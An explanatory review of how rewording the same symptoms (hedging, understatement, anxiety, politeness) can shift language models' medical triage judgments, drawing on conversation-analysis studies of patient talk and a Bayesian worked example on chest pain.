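# Why the same situation in different words can change a language model's judgment

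## What does it mean to put the same situation in different words?

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that reply to text with text. Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot and ask how urgently they need help. A good answer depends on the facts of the situation, but the answer a person gets may also depend on how they word those facts. Two messages can report the same danger, one flatly and one in a panic. Researchers measure the effect of wording by writing one case in several ways and comparing the model's answers. The richest evidence comes from medical triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it.

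An invented case shows what such a test varies and what it has to hold still. A 54-year-old has had a tight chest for 40 minutes and is sweating. It began on the stairs and has not let up. Here are five ways of writing that down, with the shared facts in bold:

- Clinical prose: "**54-year-old** with **ongoing chest tightness, 40 minutes**, and **diaphoresis**. **Onset on climbing stairs.**"
- Plain report: "I'm **54**. **My chest is tight**, it's been like this for **40 minutes**, and **I'm sweating**. It **started on the stairs**."
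- Understatement: "**54** here. **Chest's still a bit tight**, **40 minutes** now, and **I'm a little sweaty**. **Came on going up the stairs**. Nothing dramatic."
- Anxious appeal: "Please help me, I'm so scared. I'm **54**, **my chest is tight** and it won't stop, it's been **40 minutes**, **I'm sweating**. It **started on the stairs**. What's happening to me??"
- Apologetic hedging: "Sorry to bother you, I'm sure you have more urgent people to see to. I'm **54** and **my chest is sort of tight**, maybe **40 minutes** now, and I think **I'm sweating**. It **started on the stairs**, I think. Sorry again."

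(Diaphoresis is the clinical word for sweating.) All five call for the same response. The *Heart attack* page for the public from the NHS, Britain's health service, lists chest pain that feels tight as a reason to call 999. NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), a guideline for clinicians in England, lists pain that lasts over 15 minutes and pain with marked sweating among the signs of an acute coronary syndrome. Acute coronary syndromes are a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks.

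Two further versions look like more of the same, but they are not:

- Altered fact: "I'm 54. My chest was tight for 40 minutes and I was sweating. It started on the stairs. It has eased off."
- Added testimony: "I'm 54. My chest is tight, it's been like this for 40 minutes, and I'm sweating. It started on the stairs. My wife says it's nothing."

"It has eased off" describes a medically different situation from the understated message, even though the two sound similar. NICE guidance tells clinicians to check first whether the person is currently in pain. Someone whose pain stopped within the last 12 hours still goes to hospital as an emergency if their ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) is abnormal or unavailable, but is referred for same-day assessment if it is normal. The right advice for someone at home without an ECG would probably stay the same. But a model that gave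 this message a less urgent answer would be responding to a change in the facts, perhaps badly, so researchers should not count the difference as an effect of wording.

The wife's remark changes none of the symptoms but adds a second person's opinion of them. How much weight that opinion deserves is a question about evidence. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on cases built from a template. The template had a separate slot for an "anchoring statement", so the researchers could add or omit one without changing the symptoms.

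### Names for the differences

The clinical note and the plain report differ in register, a way of speaking or writing tied to a situation or a kind of speaker. Chatty talk and deferential politeness are also registers. The anxious appeal differs from the plain report mainly in affect, the emotion a message displays. Affect can also be calm or irritated. Understatement presents something as smaller or less serious than the speaker has reason to think it is. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "maybe" or "sort of", that weakens a claim.

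Hedging makes the speaker sound less sure ("I think my chest is tight"), while understatement makes the problem sound less serious ("my chest is a bit tight"). Existing tests often mix the two. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared models with physicians on triage decisions and had a model rewrite patients' messages in an "uncertain" tone. The hedges they asked for included "I think" and "maybe", but also "a bit" and "a little". Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote hospital cases in six styles: neutral record prose, high politeness, low education, high anxiety, dialect and high health literacy. Xia calls all six styles registers, even high anxiety, and the polite style combines apologies, requests and hedges. So two studies of "tone" may have varied different features of the wording.

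Readers also can't recognize understatement from the text alone. HEXI's *Heart attack*, part of a collection of patient interviews at Oxford, includes a woman with mild chest pain who thought it might be her hiatus hernia. She rang a health line, began to sweat during the call, and the nurse sent an ambulance. If she had written "a bit of chest pain", she would have been describing a mild symptom accurately, not understating it, and she would have been in just as much danger. Test designers can avoid this problem by fixing the facts before they write the messages. The invented case, for example, stipulates that the tightness is equally bad in all five versions.

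Even so, wording and content are hard to separate. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs during a conversation, presents one chest-pain case in four communication styles based on one outline. In the "accurate" style, the patient describes the pain carefully, then says they didn't think much of it at first because it wasn't severe.

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the stated facts the same. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the two texts, whether phrases or whole documents, must mean the same thing, however much their vocabulary and grammar differ. Shared vocabulary is not a reliable sign of a paraphrase. In Wahle's examples, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common, while dropping "not"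 from a sentence reverses its meaning but keeps nearly every word. The looser definition suits the study of models better because a rewording can change the facts by accident. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a clinician checked 60 rewrites and found that eight had altered the urgency or the content.

Xia guarded against this with "fact anchors", a list made for each case before any rewriting. It recorded the onset, the trigger, the main symptom, the accompanying symptoms and the important negatives (things the patient does not have). Any rewrite that departed from the list was redone. For the invented case, the list would be "40 minutes ago, stairs, tight chest, sweating, no negatives given". Checking against such a list would catch "it has eased off" only if someone had recorded that the tightness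 is still there.

### How a model gets from a message to a judgment

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt asks for a single letter, that letter is the judgment. If the prompt allows prose, somebody (often a second model) has to read the advice and decide how urgent it is. No step in this process first separates the facts in the message from their wording, so "sweating" and "sorry" enter the same calculation. Wording can therefore change the probabilities, but only experiments can show whether it changes them enough to alter the advice.

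The pick is usually partly random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice, with the weighting controlled by a setting called temperature. A token with score *z* has a chance of being picked proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that for the plain report, at a temperature of 1, "go to the emergency department" has a 60% chance and "see a doctor within two days" has 40%. About four in ten identical requests would then get the less urgent answer. At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes roughly 69 to 31, and at zero the model always picks the more likely option.

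Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the answer should stay the same. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to how computers round long sums. The last digit depends on the order of addition, which can depend on which other requests the machine handles in the same batch. When two options are almost tied, that digit decides between them. Near-ties are presumably most common in borderline cases, where one would also expect wording to matter most, so the effects of rounding and wording are easy to confuse.

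Run-to-run noise is the variation in a model's answers when it receives exactly the same input more than once. Xia sent every message three times at temperature zero and counted how often the leading diagnosis was the same all three times. This happened 95.1% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only 79.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 17.8% for MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model. Free-text diagnoses can differ in detail without differing in substance, so the models' judgments may have changed less than these figures suggest. Even for the most consistent model, one changed answer after one change of wording is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

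A change of wording counts only when it alters more answers than repeating the original text does. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) makes this comparison on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. When the researchers reran the original text, 3% of the choices changed. When they reworded the sentences that carried the ethical conflict, by varying amounts up to replacing every word, the average stayed below 9%. Reversing the ethical content raised it to 23%. Without the rerun, a reader would attribute all the changes under paraphrase to wording, although about a third or more of them would probably have happened anyway.

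Noise can also be much larger than 3%. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of automated triage, a method that relied on web search changed its prediction at least once across repeated runs in 13 of 50 cases (26%). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because more repetitions give each prediction more chances to change. A fair test of wording therefore has to repeat the same wording as many times as it tries different ones.

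### Counting what changes

Most triage experiments use vignettes, which are short written cases that serve as test items. A controlled change to a test item is called a perturbation, and the perturbations discussed here are meant to change the wording but not the facts. Gourabathina and colleagues started from messages such as a Reddit post by someone whose arms sometimes hurt after a sneeze. For a "colorful" tone, they had a model add a few intensifiers, and "My arms sometimes hurt" became "My arms really sometimes hurt", which few people would write. For an uncertain tone, "Should I be worried?!" became "I'm not sure if I should be worried?", which softens the question without changing the symptom. Each model being tested then answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

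Fraile Navarro and colleagues complain that the ChatGPT Health vignettes are written in the first person but are more precise than any patient would be, with exact durations and counted puffs of an inhaler. The invented case has the same fault because it gives "40 minutes" where a frightened person might well write "ages". But if one version said "ages", the versions would no longer give the same duration.

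In other studies, the model chooses a level of urgency instead of answering yes or no. The advice in the scale below comes from the ChatGPT Health study. The typical cases come from *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which uses four very similar levels.

| Level | Advice | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home | Mild, routine or self-limited complaints |
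| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks | Persistent symptoms, medication renewals |
| C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours | Worsening pain, signs of infection |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Severe chest pain, stroke-like symptoms, collapse |

Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the reference judgment calls for, and over-triage is advising more urgent care. People make the reference judgment. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians classified each vignette separately and then agreed on an answer, sometimes accepting two neighboring levels. The 54-year-old belongs at D, the top of the scale, so any other letter is under-triage. Zhou and Li call a gap of two or more levels severe, which here would mean A or B. Sending someone with an ordinary sore throat to the emergency department would be over-triage. Some of the typical cases in the table are defined by words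 of degree, with "mild" at the less urgent end and "severe" at the more urgent end, so a patient who plays down a heart attack describes an emergency in words from the less urgent end.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the judgment changes when only the wording changes. Suppose a model triages 100 vignettes in plain wording and again in understated wording, and 13 judgments change. The flip rate is 13%. If rerunning the plain wording changes four judgments, noise would account for about four of the 13. Now suppose ten of the 13 judgments became less urgent. Six of these had been right and are now under-triaged (not urgent enough), and four had been over-triaged (too urgent) and are now right. The other three became more urgent, which corrects two cases of under-triage and turns one right answer into over-triage. The model loses seven right answers and gains six, so its accuracy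 falls by one point, but it under-triages four more cases than before.

*perturber* (2026) found the same cancelling in real tests when it applied small slips of the kind users make to multiple-choice questions. Swapping in easily confused words barely changed average accuracy on any model, yet around fifty answers changed on each. The flip rate counts such changes but doesn't show whether they did harm. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found two models that each flipped on about 19.5% of items under one kind of perturbation, though one lost six points of accuracy and the other eight. In triage, the direction of the flips matters at least as much as their number.

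With these measures, researchers can investigate three questions. Do models' judgments shift by more than noise when the facts stay the same? If so, did the model fail to detect the danger, or did something else about the message change its answer? And how should researchers choose the wordings for a test, given that the messages they write may differ from those that people with a tight chest actually send?

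## How do patients present and play down their complaints to doctors?

The best evidence on how people word a complaint comes from recordings of visits to the doctor. In the early 1980s, sociologists began applying conversation analysis to medicine, studying recorded talk turn by turn to find how speakers get things done with it. Heritage and Maynard (2006) explain in *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction* that this work rests on the idea that patients bring their ordinary habits of talk into the clinic, including the ways they tell friends about their troubles. Many of the studies look at the problem presentation, the stretch of talk in which a patient first says what is wrong. Patients often play down their complaints there, in regular ways and for understandable reasons.

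### Arguing from a transcript

Conversation analysts transcribe how people speak as well as the words they use. *Soliciting patients' presenting concerns* (Robinson, 2006) examines 182 recorded visits to doctors in Britain, California and Texas. In one, a doctor opens a visit about a sore arm with "How is it?" Half a second later the patient answers "Its fi:ne=its: (0.8) >still a bit< so:re", then adds that it's all right now. The colons mark stretched sounds, the number is a silence in seconds, and the arrows enclose words spoken quickly.

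Robinson examines what each speaker takes for granted. The doctor says "it" without naming the arm, so he assumes the patient knows what he means. The patient uses "still" and "now" to compare the arm with how it was at the last visit, so the patient assumes the doctor remembers. Robinson concludes that doctors use "How is it?" to ask for an update on an old problem and "What can I do for you today?" to ask about a new problem.

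Analysts judge what a remark does mainly by how the next speaker treats it. Tremblett, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *The Basis of Patient Resistance to Opportunistic Discussions About Weight*, call this the next-turn proof procedure. Analysts also collect similar cases and look for what they share. In 237 recordings of British family doctors (GPs) bringing up a patient's weight, Tremblett and colleagues found 45 responses in which patients openly resisted the advice. Analysts can then check some claims by counting. Robinson had 77 visits about new problems, and doctors opened 68 of them with a question suited to a new problem and none with a question suited to an old one.

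A transcript can show that a doctor treated "a bit sore" as good news, but not how much the arm hurt. Understatement is therefore as hard to prove from a recording as from a written message. Analysts can identify mild wording and work out its function at that point in the conversation. The invented patient whose chest is "still a bit tight" uses nearly the same words as the patient with the sore arm, but had no earlier visit for "still" to refer to.

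### Showing that the problem deserves a doctor

Patients tend to treat a visit to the doctor as something they have to justify. John Heritage and Jeffrey Robinson develop this point in "Accounting for the visit", a chapter of Heritage and Maynard's *Communication in Medical Care* (2006). They say that patients try to establish the "doctorability" of their problem, meaning that it is worth a doctor's attention.

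A woman in Robinson's recordings explains, without being asked, why she has come to the doctor. She says she has pain in her shoulder and the top of her arm, and goes straight on to "thuh reason I'm here is". A couple of years ago her other shoulder froze and she needed surgery. Now this one is starting to get stuck, and she wants to stop it in time. Her history gives her a good enough reason to come, which the pain alone might not have seemed to do.

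The doctor later asks how long it has been bothering her. She says about two weeks, and he replies "Just two weeks". Before he has quite finished, she says that it's getting "a little bit stiffer an' stiffer". He has just made the problem sound recent, and she seems to be answering that it's getting worse. Anyone who sorted patients' sentences by their hedges, without the surrounding conversation, would probably miss this and count hers as understatement because of "a little bit".

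Parents do something similar for their children. *How communication affects prescription decisions in consultations for acute illness in children* (Cabral, Horwood and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies that observed such visits. Parents often justified coming by telling a story of extreme or abnormal events. In 1986 the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz coined the term "extreme-case formulations" for descriptions that go to the end of a scale, such as "all night", "never" or "completely". Speakers use them to defend a complaint that they expect someone to doubt. A parent who says "He was up all night" may be honestly telling the doctor that the night was unusual, even if the child slept for some of it.

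Some patients cite outside support for their visit, such as a relative who told them to come or information from the internet. *Combining patient talk about internet use during primary care consultations* describes patients who used what they had found online to show that their problem was doctorable, or worth a doctor's attention, and who disclosed it carefully to avoid disrupting the visit. The wife in the invented case, who "says it's nothing", would instead be a reason not to have asked.

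### Neither a complainer nor careless

When patients justify a visit, they risk looking like complainers, or like people who watch their own bodies too closely, if they make too much of a small symptom, and careless if they have put up with an obvious one for weeks. Timothy Halkowski's chapter in the same volume is about the stories patients tell to avoid both impressions. In describing how they discovered the symptom, patients say they first thought it was something ordinary and then noticed something that didn't fit that explanation.

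Jefferson (2004) also studied the phrase "At first I thought" outside medicine, as "a normalizing device for extraordinary events". People who say they first assumed an ordinary explanation seem level-headed, which makes the alarming part of their story easier to believe. The Oxford interviewee told her story this way, saying she first put her chest pain down to a hiatus hernia and then began to sweat. The patient in *BayesBench* who describes the pain carefully but didn't think much of it at first does the same.

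In such a story, the mild part comes first and the worrying part second. A listener who settles on an answer after the first half will think the patient is less ill than the whole story suggests, and a chatbot that relied heavily on the opening complaint would make the same mistake. A paraphrase can also mislead if it keeps "thought it was heartburn" but drops the reason the patient stopped thinking so, because a rejected explanation then appears to be the patient's current view.

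Laughter is another way of appearing level-headed. Jefferson (1984), in *On the organization of laughter in talk about troubles*, found that people often laugh when telling others about their problems, and that the listener usually doesn't join in. By laughing, the teller displays what Jefferson calls "troubles resistance", meaning that the trouble is real but the teller is bearing up. By staying serious, the listener treats it as a trouble. If the 54-year-old rang a friend and said, laughing, "I'm absolutely dripping here", a friend who laughed along would have misunderstood.

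But people also laugh for other reasons, so a laugh alone is little evidence of severity. For *Talking about chronic pain*, Declercq (2021) recorded 13 consultations at a Belgian pain clinic. In one, a doctor reminds a man with pelvic pain of an earlier suggestion to see a psychologist. The man answers, in translation, "that that I remember too hahahaha but", then says that a psychologist won't fix a physical problem. Declercq reads the laugh as softening his disagreement.

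People can also use flat, precise reporting to defend themselves. Jefferson (1985) noticed that people described a trouble in intense detail when the listener might have taken it for their own misconduct. The detail seemed to work as evidence that they were unlucky and not at fault. A patient who explains exactly what they were doing when the pain began and what they took for it may be defending themselves as well as informing the doctor.

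Patients who speak mildly may therefore be seriously worried, though it's hard to say how often this happens. Heritage and Maynard recount an early American study of 800 pediatric visits in which a quarter of the parents said they had not mentioned their greatest concern, for lack of opportunity or encouragement. In interviews for *Patient and practitioners' views on the most important outcomes*, some patients described themselves as only mildly worried, with phrases like "I just wanted to make sure". Most said they had been moderately or extremely concerned at least once recently, and four had feared a heart attack. Neither study compared how afraid patients were with the words they used with the doctor. The evidence that patients soften serious worries comes more from close readings of particular conversations than from counts.

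### What doctors make of the wording

Doctors respond to these differences, and sometimes misread them. The clearest example comes from Tanya Stivers's work on children with coughs, sore throats and earache. Stivers distinguished between opening the visit with a symptoms-only presentation, which describes what is wrong, and opening it with a candidate diagnosis, which also offers a name for it. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, contrast "I cough a lot, especially at night" with "I'm worried it's strep throat". Strep throat is a bacterial infection, so naming it suggests treatment with an antibiotic. Most illnesses with these symptoms are viral, and antibiotics do not treat viruses.

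Doctors were more likely to believe that parents wanted antibiotics when the parents had offered a diagnosis. But Heritage and Maynard report that parents who had said before the visit that they expected an antibiotic were equally likely to open with a diagnosis or without one, so the wording was a bad clue to what they wanted. Naming an illness may have been how some parents expressed worry.

In another study that Heritage and Maynard describe, doctors prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time when they thought the parent wanted them and 7% when they didn't. Parents' stated expectations did not significantly predict inappropriate prescribing once other factors were taken into account. Doctors also diagnosed middle ear infections in 49% of children when they thought the parent wanted antibiotics and in 13% when they didn't. These are associations, and a child who looks sicker could prompt both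 the parent's guess and the doctor's prescription, so the figures can't show how much of the difference came from the parents' wording.

An ordinary explanation for symptoms can make doctors less likely to treat them. According to Stivers and Tate, patients who present low mood as the natural result of stress are less likely to receive an antidepressant than those who focus on the symptoms. Patients who say that their symptoms stop them from working or looking after the house are more likely to receive treatment, even when the symptoms they describe are about equally severe. When patients attribute a problem to an everyday cause, such as back pain from driving a different car, doctors usually agree, if cautiously. That is sensible for most back pain, but would be less so if a patient blamed a tight chest on climbing the stairs.

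Cabral and colleagues found that clinicians also use words that make an illness sound minor, often to reassure a parent or prepare them for a decision not to prescribe. One nurse on an Australian telephone line told a caller that a child at 37.4°C was "probably feeling a little bit uncomfortable but that's okay". The parent may still be trying to show that the call was justified. The two can then misunderstand each other about how serious the illness is, and the doctor may take the parent's further questions as a demand for medicine.

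The stakes are higher after hours, when the doctor has to decide by telephone whether the patient can wait. *Mis-alignments in 'after-hours' calls to a British GP's practice* (Drew, 2006) examines calls in which doctor and caller came to differ over how serious the problem was. Hopton, Hogg and McKee asked 46 people who had made such calls to an Edinburgh practice why they had rung. Symptoms were the main reason, but callers said their own feelings had also led them to ring. If a caller reports only the symptoms, the doctor doesn't hear about those feelings and can't see the caller's face.

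### How doctors draw out what was softened

Patients usually revise or add to their first version of a complaint as the conversation goes on. Another of Robinson's recordings begins with the doctor reading the notes and saying "Your ear's poppin'. huh". The patient agrees, suggests fluid or a build-up of wax, and adds that it's not as bad today. The doctor says nothing for a second and a half, and the patient then volunteers that it started a week or two ago. Later, the doctor asks about drainage, and the patient says "Only with cue tips" (cotton swabs). The doctor asks what color it is, and after another pause the patient says it is dark orange.

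Robinson uses this exchange to show that both speakers treat the problem as new. It also shows how much "not as bad" can leave out. The patient hid nothing and probably answered each question truthfully, but mentioned the discharge and its color only because the doctor asked about them, and gave the length of the illness after a silence.

The way a doctor words a question affects how much patients say. Heritage and Maynard report that patients' answers to "What can I do for you today?" are about four times as long as their answers to "Sore throat and runny nose for two days, huh?" Later in the visit, doctors often word questions about serious symptoms so that "no" is the easy reply, as in "You're not coughing up blood, right?" For most patients "no" is also true, but this wording encourages those who are already anxious to avoid making a fuss to keep avoiding it. Doctors can also miss information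 that patients volunteer. Beach and Mandelbaum describe "delicate moments" in which patients mention something about their lives beyond what the doctor was asking about.

Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested how much a single word in the doctor's question could affect whether patients' concerns were addressed. They recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with an acute problem. Patients listed their concerns in a survey before the visit, and the researchers videotaped the visit. They counted a listed concern as unmet if it wasn't addressed during the visit.

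Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask after the patient had presented the main complaint: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". English speakers mostly use "any" in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones ("I have some pain"), so "anything else?" slightly favors the answer "no".

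Asking with "something" eliminated 78% of the unmet concerns found in the usual visits. The odds of an unmet concern were about 0.15 times those in the usual visits (p = .001). Asking with "anything" made no statistically significant difference compared with not asking (p = .122). Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". Neither question made visits longer.

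With only 20 doctors, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a p-value of .122 doesn't prove that "anything" is useless. The trial also measured only whether concerns came up, not how strongly patients put them. Still, this is unusually good evidence for the field, because the researchers changed the wording themselves instead of comparing doctors who happened to talk differently.

Doctors seldom ask early in a visit whether patients have other concerns or questions. Stivers and Tate cite an analysis of 407 visits in which doctors asked this in only 18%, although patients bring three concerns on average. Stuart and colleagues (2018) note that when "Any questions?" comes near the end, patients tend to hear it as a sign that the visit is over. *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns* (Robinson and Heritage, 2016) found in 144 videotaped visits that questions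 about additional concerns steer patients away from problems that a doctor has already diagnosed, including much chronic illness.

### From talk to typing

This research covers a narrow range of people and illnesses. Of the 13 studies that Cabral and colleagues reviewed, eight were British or American, and two American studies by Stivers supplied 669 of the 1,032 consultations. The smallest studies had two consultations each. Cabral and colleagues rated most of the analyses as credible but found it hard to tell how far they applied elsewhere, because researchers had often recorded whichever clinics and patients they could get. Most of the recordings also concern everyday complaints. Consultations about sore throats are much easier to record than those about heart attacks, and people may present the two quite differently.

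Nearly all of these patients were speaking, face to face or by telephone, and a typed message to a chatbot keeps only part of how they presented their complaints.

| Feature | What it can do in talk | What is left in a typed message |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges and words of degree | Soften a claim, or make a worsening sound less dramatic | The words, without the tone of voice |
| Order of telling | Put the ordinary explanation before the alarming sign | The order, if the writer includes both |
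| Reported opinions and candidate diagnoses | Bring in support, or hint at what the patient fears | The opinion, without the doubt or conviction in the voice |
| Silences | Signal difficulty, or leave room to say more | Nothing |
| Laughter | Show that the patient is bearing up, or soften a disagreement | At most a "haha" or an emoji that the writer chose to add |
| Self-correction | Show the patient adjusting a claim as they make it | Usually nothing, because writers delete the first attempt |
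| Gesture and visible distress | Show where it hurts, and how much | Nothing, unless the writer describes it |

Typed messages leave out gestures, and this may matter most in an emergency. *Demonstrative Suffering* (Heath, 2002) used video of general practice consultations to show how patients re-enact their symptoms through gesture, sometimes seeming to feel them again, and how this helps justify their visit. When a patient says "it's a bit tight" while pressing a fist to the breastbone, the gesture suggests something more serious than the words do, but a typed message would include only the words.

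Writers also can't see how a listener reacts. *Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication* (McCabe and Healey, 2018) explains that speakers watch for signs of understanding and change what they're saying mid-sentence if a look or a missing nod suggests that something is wrong. A patient who says "a bit tight" and sees the doctor relax can add that it's really quite bad. Someone typing gets no reaction until the message has been sent, and then only if the reply invites more. Video and telephone visits already have a milder form of this problem. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* advises clinicians to ask for all of a patient's concerns at the outset, because patients often don't mention the main one first and there are fewer nonverbal cues to reveal it.

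Patients might also have less reason to play down their complaints when typing to a chatbot. The apologetic message in the invented case, with its "I'm sure you have more urgent people to see to", makes sense in a doctor's office with a full waiting room. With a chatbot, no other patients are waiting and nobody is there to think the writer a complainer. People may still apologize out of habit, or they may be blunter than they would be with a doctor. Recordings of clinic visits may be a useful source of realistic phrases, but they can't show how people write to a chatbot.

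## Should the wording change the judgment at all?

Suppose a model gives a less urgent answer to "my chest is a bit tight" than to "my chest is tight". Whether that is a mistake depends on how a good listener should interpret "a bit". On one view, the answer should depend only on the facts of the situation. On another, people choose their words for reasons, so a good listener treats the wording as evidence about the speaker, and sometimes about the illness. Counting every changed answer as an error assumes the first view.

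### Equal facts, equal verdicts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that rational choice requires "description invariance", meaning that people should evaluate the same problem the same way however it is worded. In the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie illustrate this with Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, about a disease that will probably kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain option. But when the same programs are described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option becomes "400 people will die", they tend to choose the gamble. The outcomes are identical, so the switch looks like a mistake.

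The case for applying this rule to triage is strong. A heart attack is no less dangerous when the patient apologizes for mentioning it. People learn their habits of speech from their families and from earlier visits to the doctor, and it seems unfair for a deferential patient to wait longer than a blunt one with the same illness. Ignoring style also protects patients from listeners who misread it, like the doctors who took a parent's suggested diagnosis as a request for antibiotics. The rule is also easy to test, because the tester only needs two messages that give the same facts in different words, and doesn't need a theory of what "a bit" means.

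Sarah Fisher, of University College London, argues that the rule of judging equivalent descriptions alike needs refining for people with imperfect knowledge, who may not recognize the equivalence. Someone who has never seen the word "diaphoresis" isn't irrational to worry more about "sweating". This defense is weaker for a language model that can define both words.

### Wording as evidence

Sher and McKenzie think the usual reading of framing experiments leaves out the speaker. A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team is generally impressive, and its failure rate if it isn't. So a listener may be right to think better of the team after hearing its success rate rather than its failure rate.

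Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two wordings "information equivalent" when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that answering two wordings differently shows irrationality only when the wordings are equivalent in this sense. They also report evidence that people tend to describe things by whatever has increased. If so, a doctor who says that 40% of patients survive, rather than that 60% die, may be hinting that survival used to be rarer.

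"Tight" and "a bit tight" probably don't give a listener the same information. People with mild symptoms presumably say "a bit" more often, so the phrase is some reason to worry less, but how much less depends on who is speaking. In *GPs' reasons for referral of patients with chest pain*, Bruyninckx, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 21 Belgian family doctors within two days of seeing a patient with chest pain. If doctors believed that a patient tended to play down symptoms, they became more suspicious of serious disease. One described a patient as a complainer who, when something was physically wrong, was "so good at pretending there isn't a problem". These doctors were adjusting for how their patients talked, but they often knew them well, whereas a chatbot reading a first message doesn't know the person who wrote it.

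A patient's manner can also be a sign of illness. *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness*, a review of studies, reports that hospital patients whose condition was getting worse showed more sadness and disgust, and less happiness and surprise, in their faces. The studies measured faces in such different ways that the reviewers could not pool the results. A frightened typed message might also carry some information about how ill the patient is.

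But much of the variation in how people describe symptoms has nothing to do with how ill they are. In *Patients With Worry* (2005), 100 primary care patients imagined having chest pain and chose from videotaped examples the way they would most likely tell their doctor. Seventeen percent would describe only the symptoms, while the others would also hint at their underlying worry or state it outright. They had all imagined the same complaint, so the differences came from the patients. Imagined choices may not match real ones, but a listener who treated every difference in style as a difference in severity would be mistaken.

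### A worked example

How strongly the phrase "a bit tight" suggests mild illness depends on the speaker's style. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people report a tight chest with few other details, and 10% of them are seriously ill. Minimizers, who habitually play things down, make up 30% of the speakers, and the rest are plain speakers. Minimizers are equally common among the seriously and mildly ill. Plain speakers say "a bit tight" in 10% of serious cases and 60% of mild ones. Minimizers say it in 80% of serious cases and 90% of mild ones.

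| Speakers | Seriously ill who say "a bit tight" | Mildly ill who say "a bit tight" | Chance that someone who says it is seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 plain speakers | 7 of 70 | 378 of 630 | 7 in 385, or 1.8% |
| 300 minimizers | 24 of 30 | 243 of 270 | 24 in 267, or 9.0% |
| All 1,000 | 31 of 100 | 621 of 900 | 31 in 652, or 4.8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The new probability of serious illness is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the probability before the person speaks, *a* is the chance that a seriously ill person would use these words, and *b* is the chance that a mildly ill person would. For a plain speaker, that is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.54). Minimizers say "a bit tight" almost regardless of how ill they are, so hearing it from one of them barely changes the original 10%.

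Whether to send someone in also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Pauker and Kassirer set out the general method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test before deciding whether to treat, but the choice here needs only one. Suppose missing an emergency is 30 times as bad as a needless visit, and let *p* be the probability of an emergency after hearing the words. Sending the person in is then worthwhile if 30*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/31 (about 3.2%). By this threshold, a known plain speaker who says the three words should stay at home, but a known minimizer or a speaker of unknown style who says them should go in.

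If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 30, an adviser who took all 652 people for plain speakers would keep them at home and miss 31 emergencies, for a total harm of 930. Sending everyone in would cause 621 needless visits, for a total of 621. An adviser who could recognize minimizers and sent in only them would cause 243 needless visits and miss seven emergencies, for a total of 453. Correcting for style therefore does the least harm overall, but it leaves seven seriously ill people at home, all of them plain speakers. Someone who cares about equal treatment might reasonably prefer to send everyone in.

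Nobody knows what share of people who write to chatbots are minimizers. With the other numbers fixed, a person of unknown style should go in as long as that share is above about 13%, so an adviser can be quite unsure of it and still give the right advice.

The other facts in the message matter more than the speaker's assumed style. If those facts put the chance of serious illness above about 17%, even a plain speaker who says "a bit tight" should go in. If they put it below about 4%, even a minimizer can stay at home. The assumed style affects the advice only between those figures. For the invented 54-year-old, who has had a tight chest for 40 minutes and is sweating, the chance is surely well above 17%. A model that answers the understated version of that message less urgently has therefore made a mistake on either view of what a good listener does.

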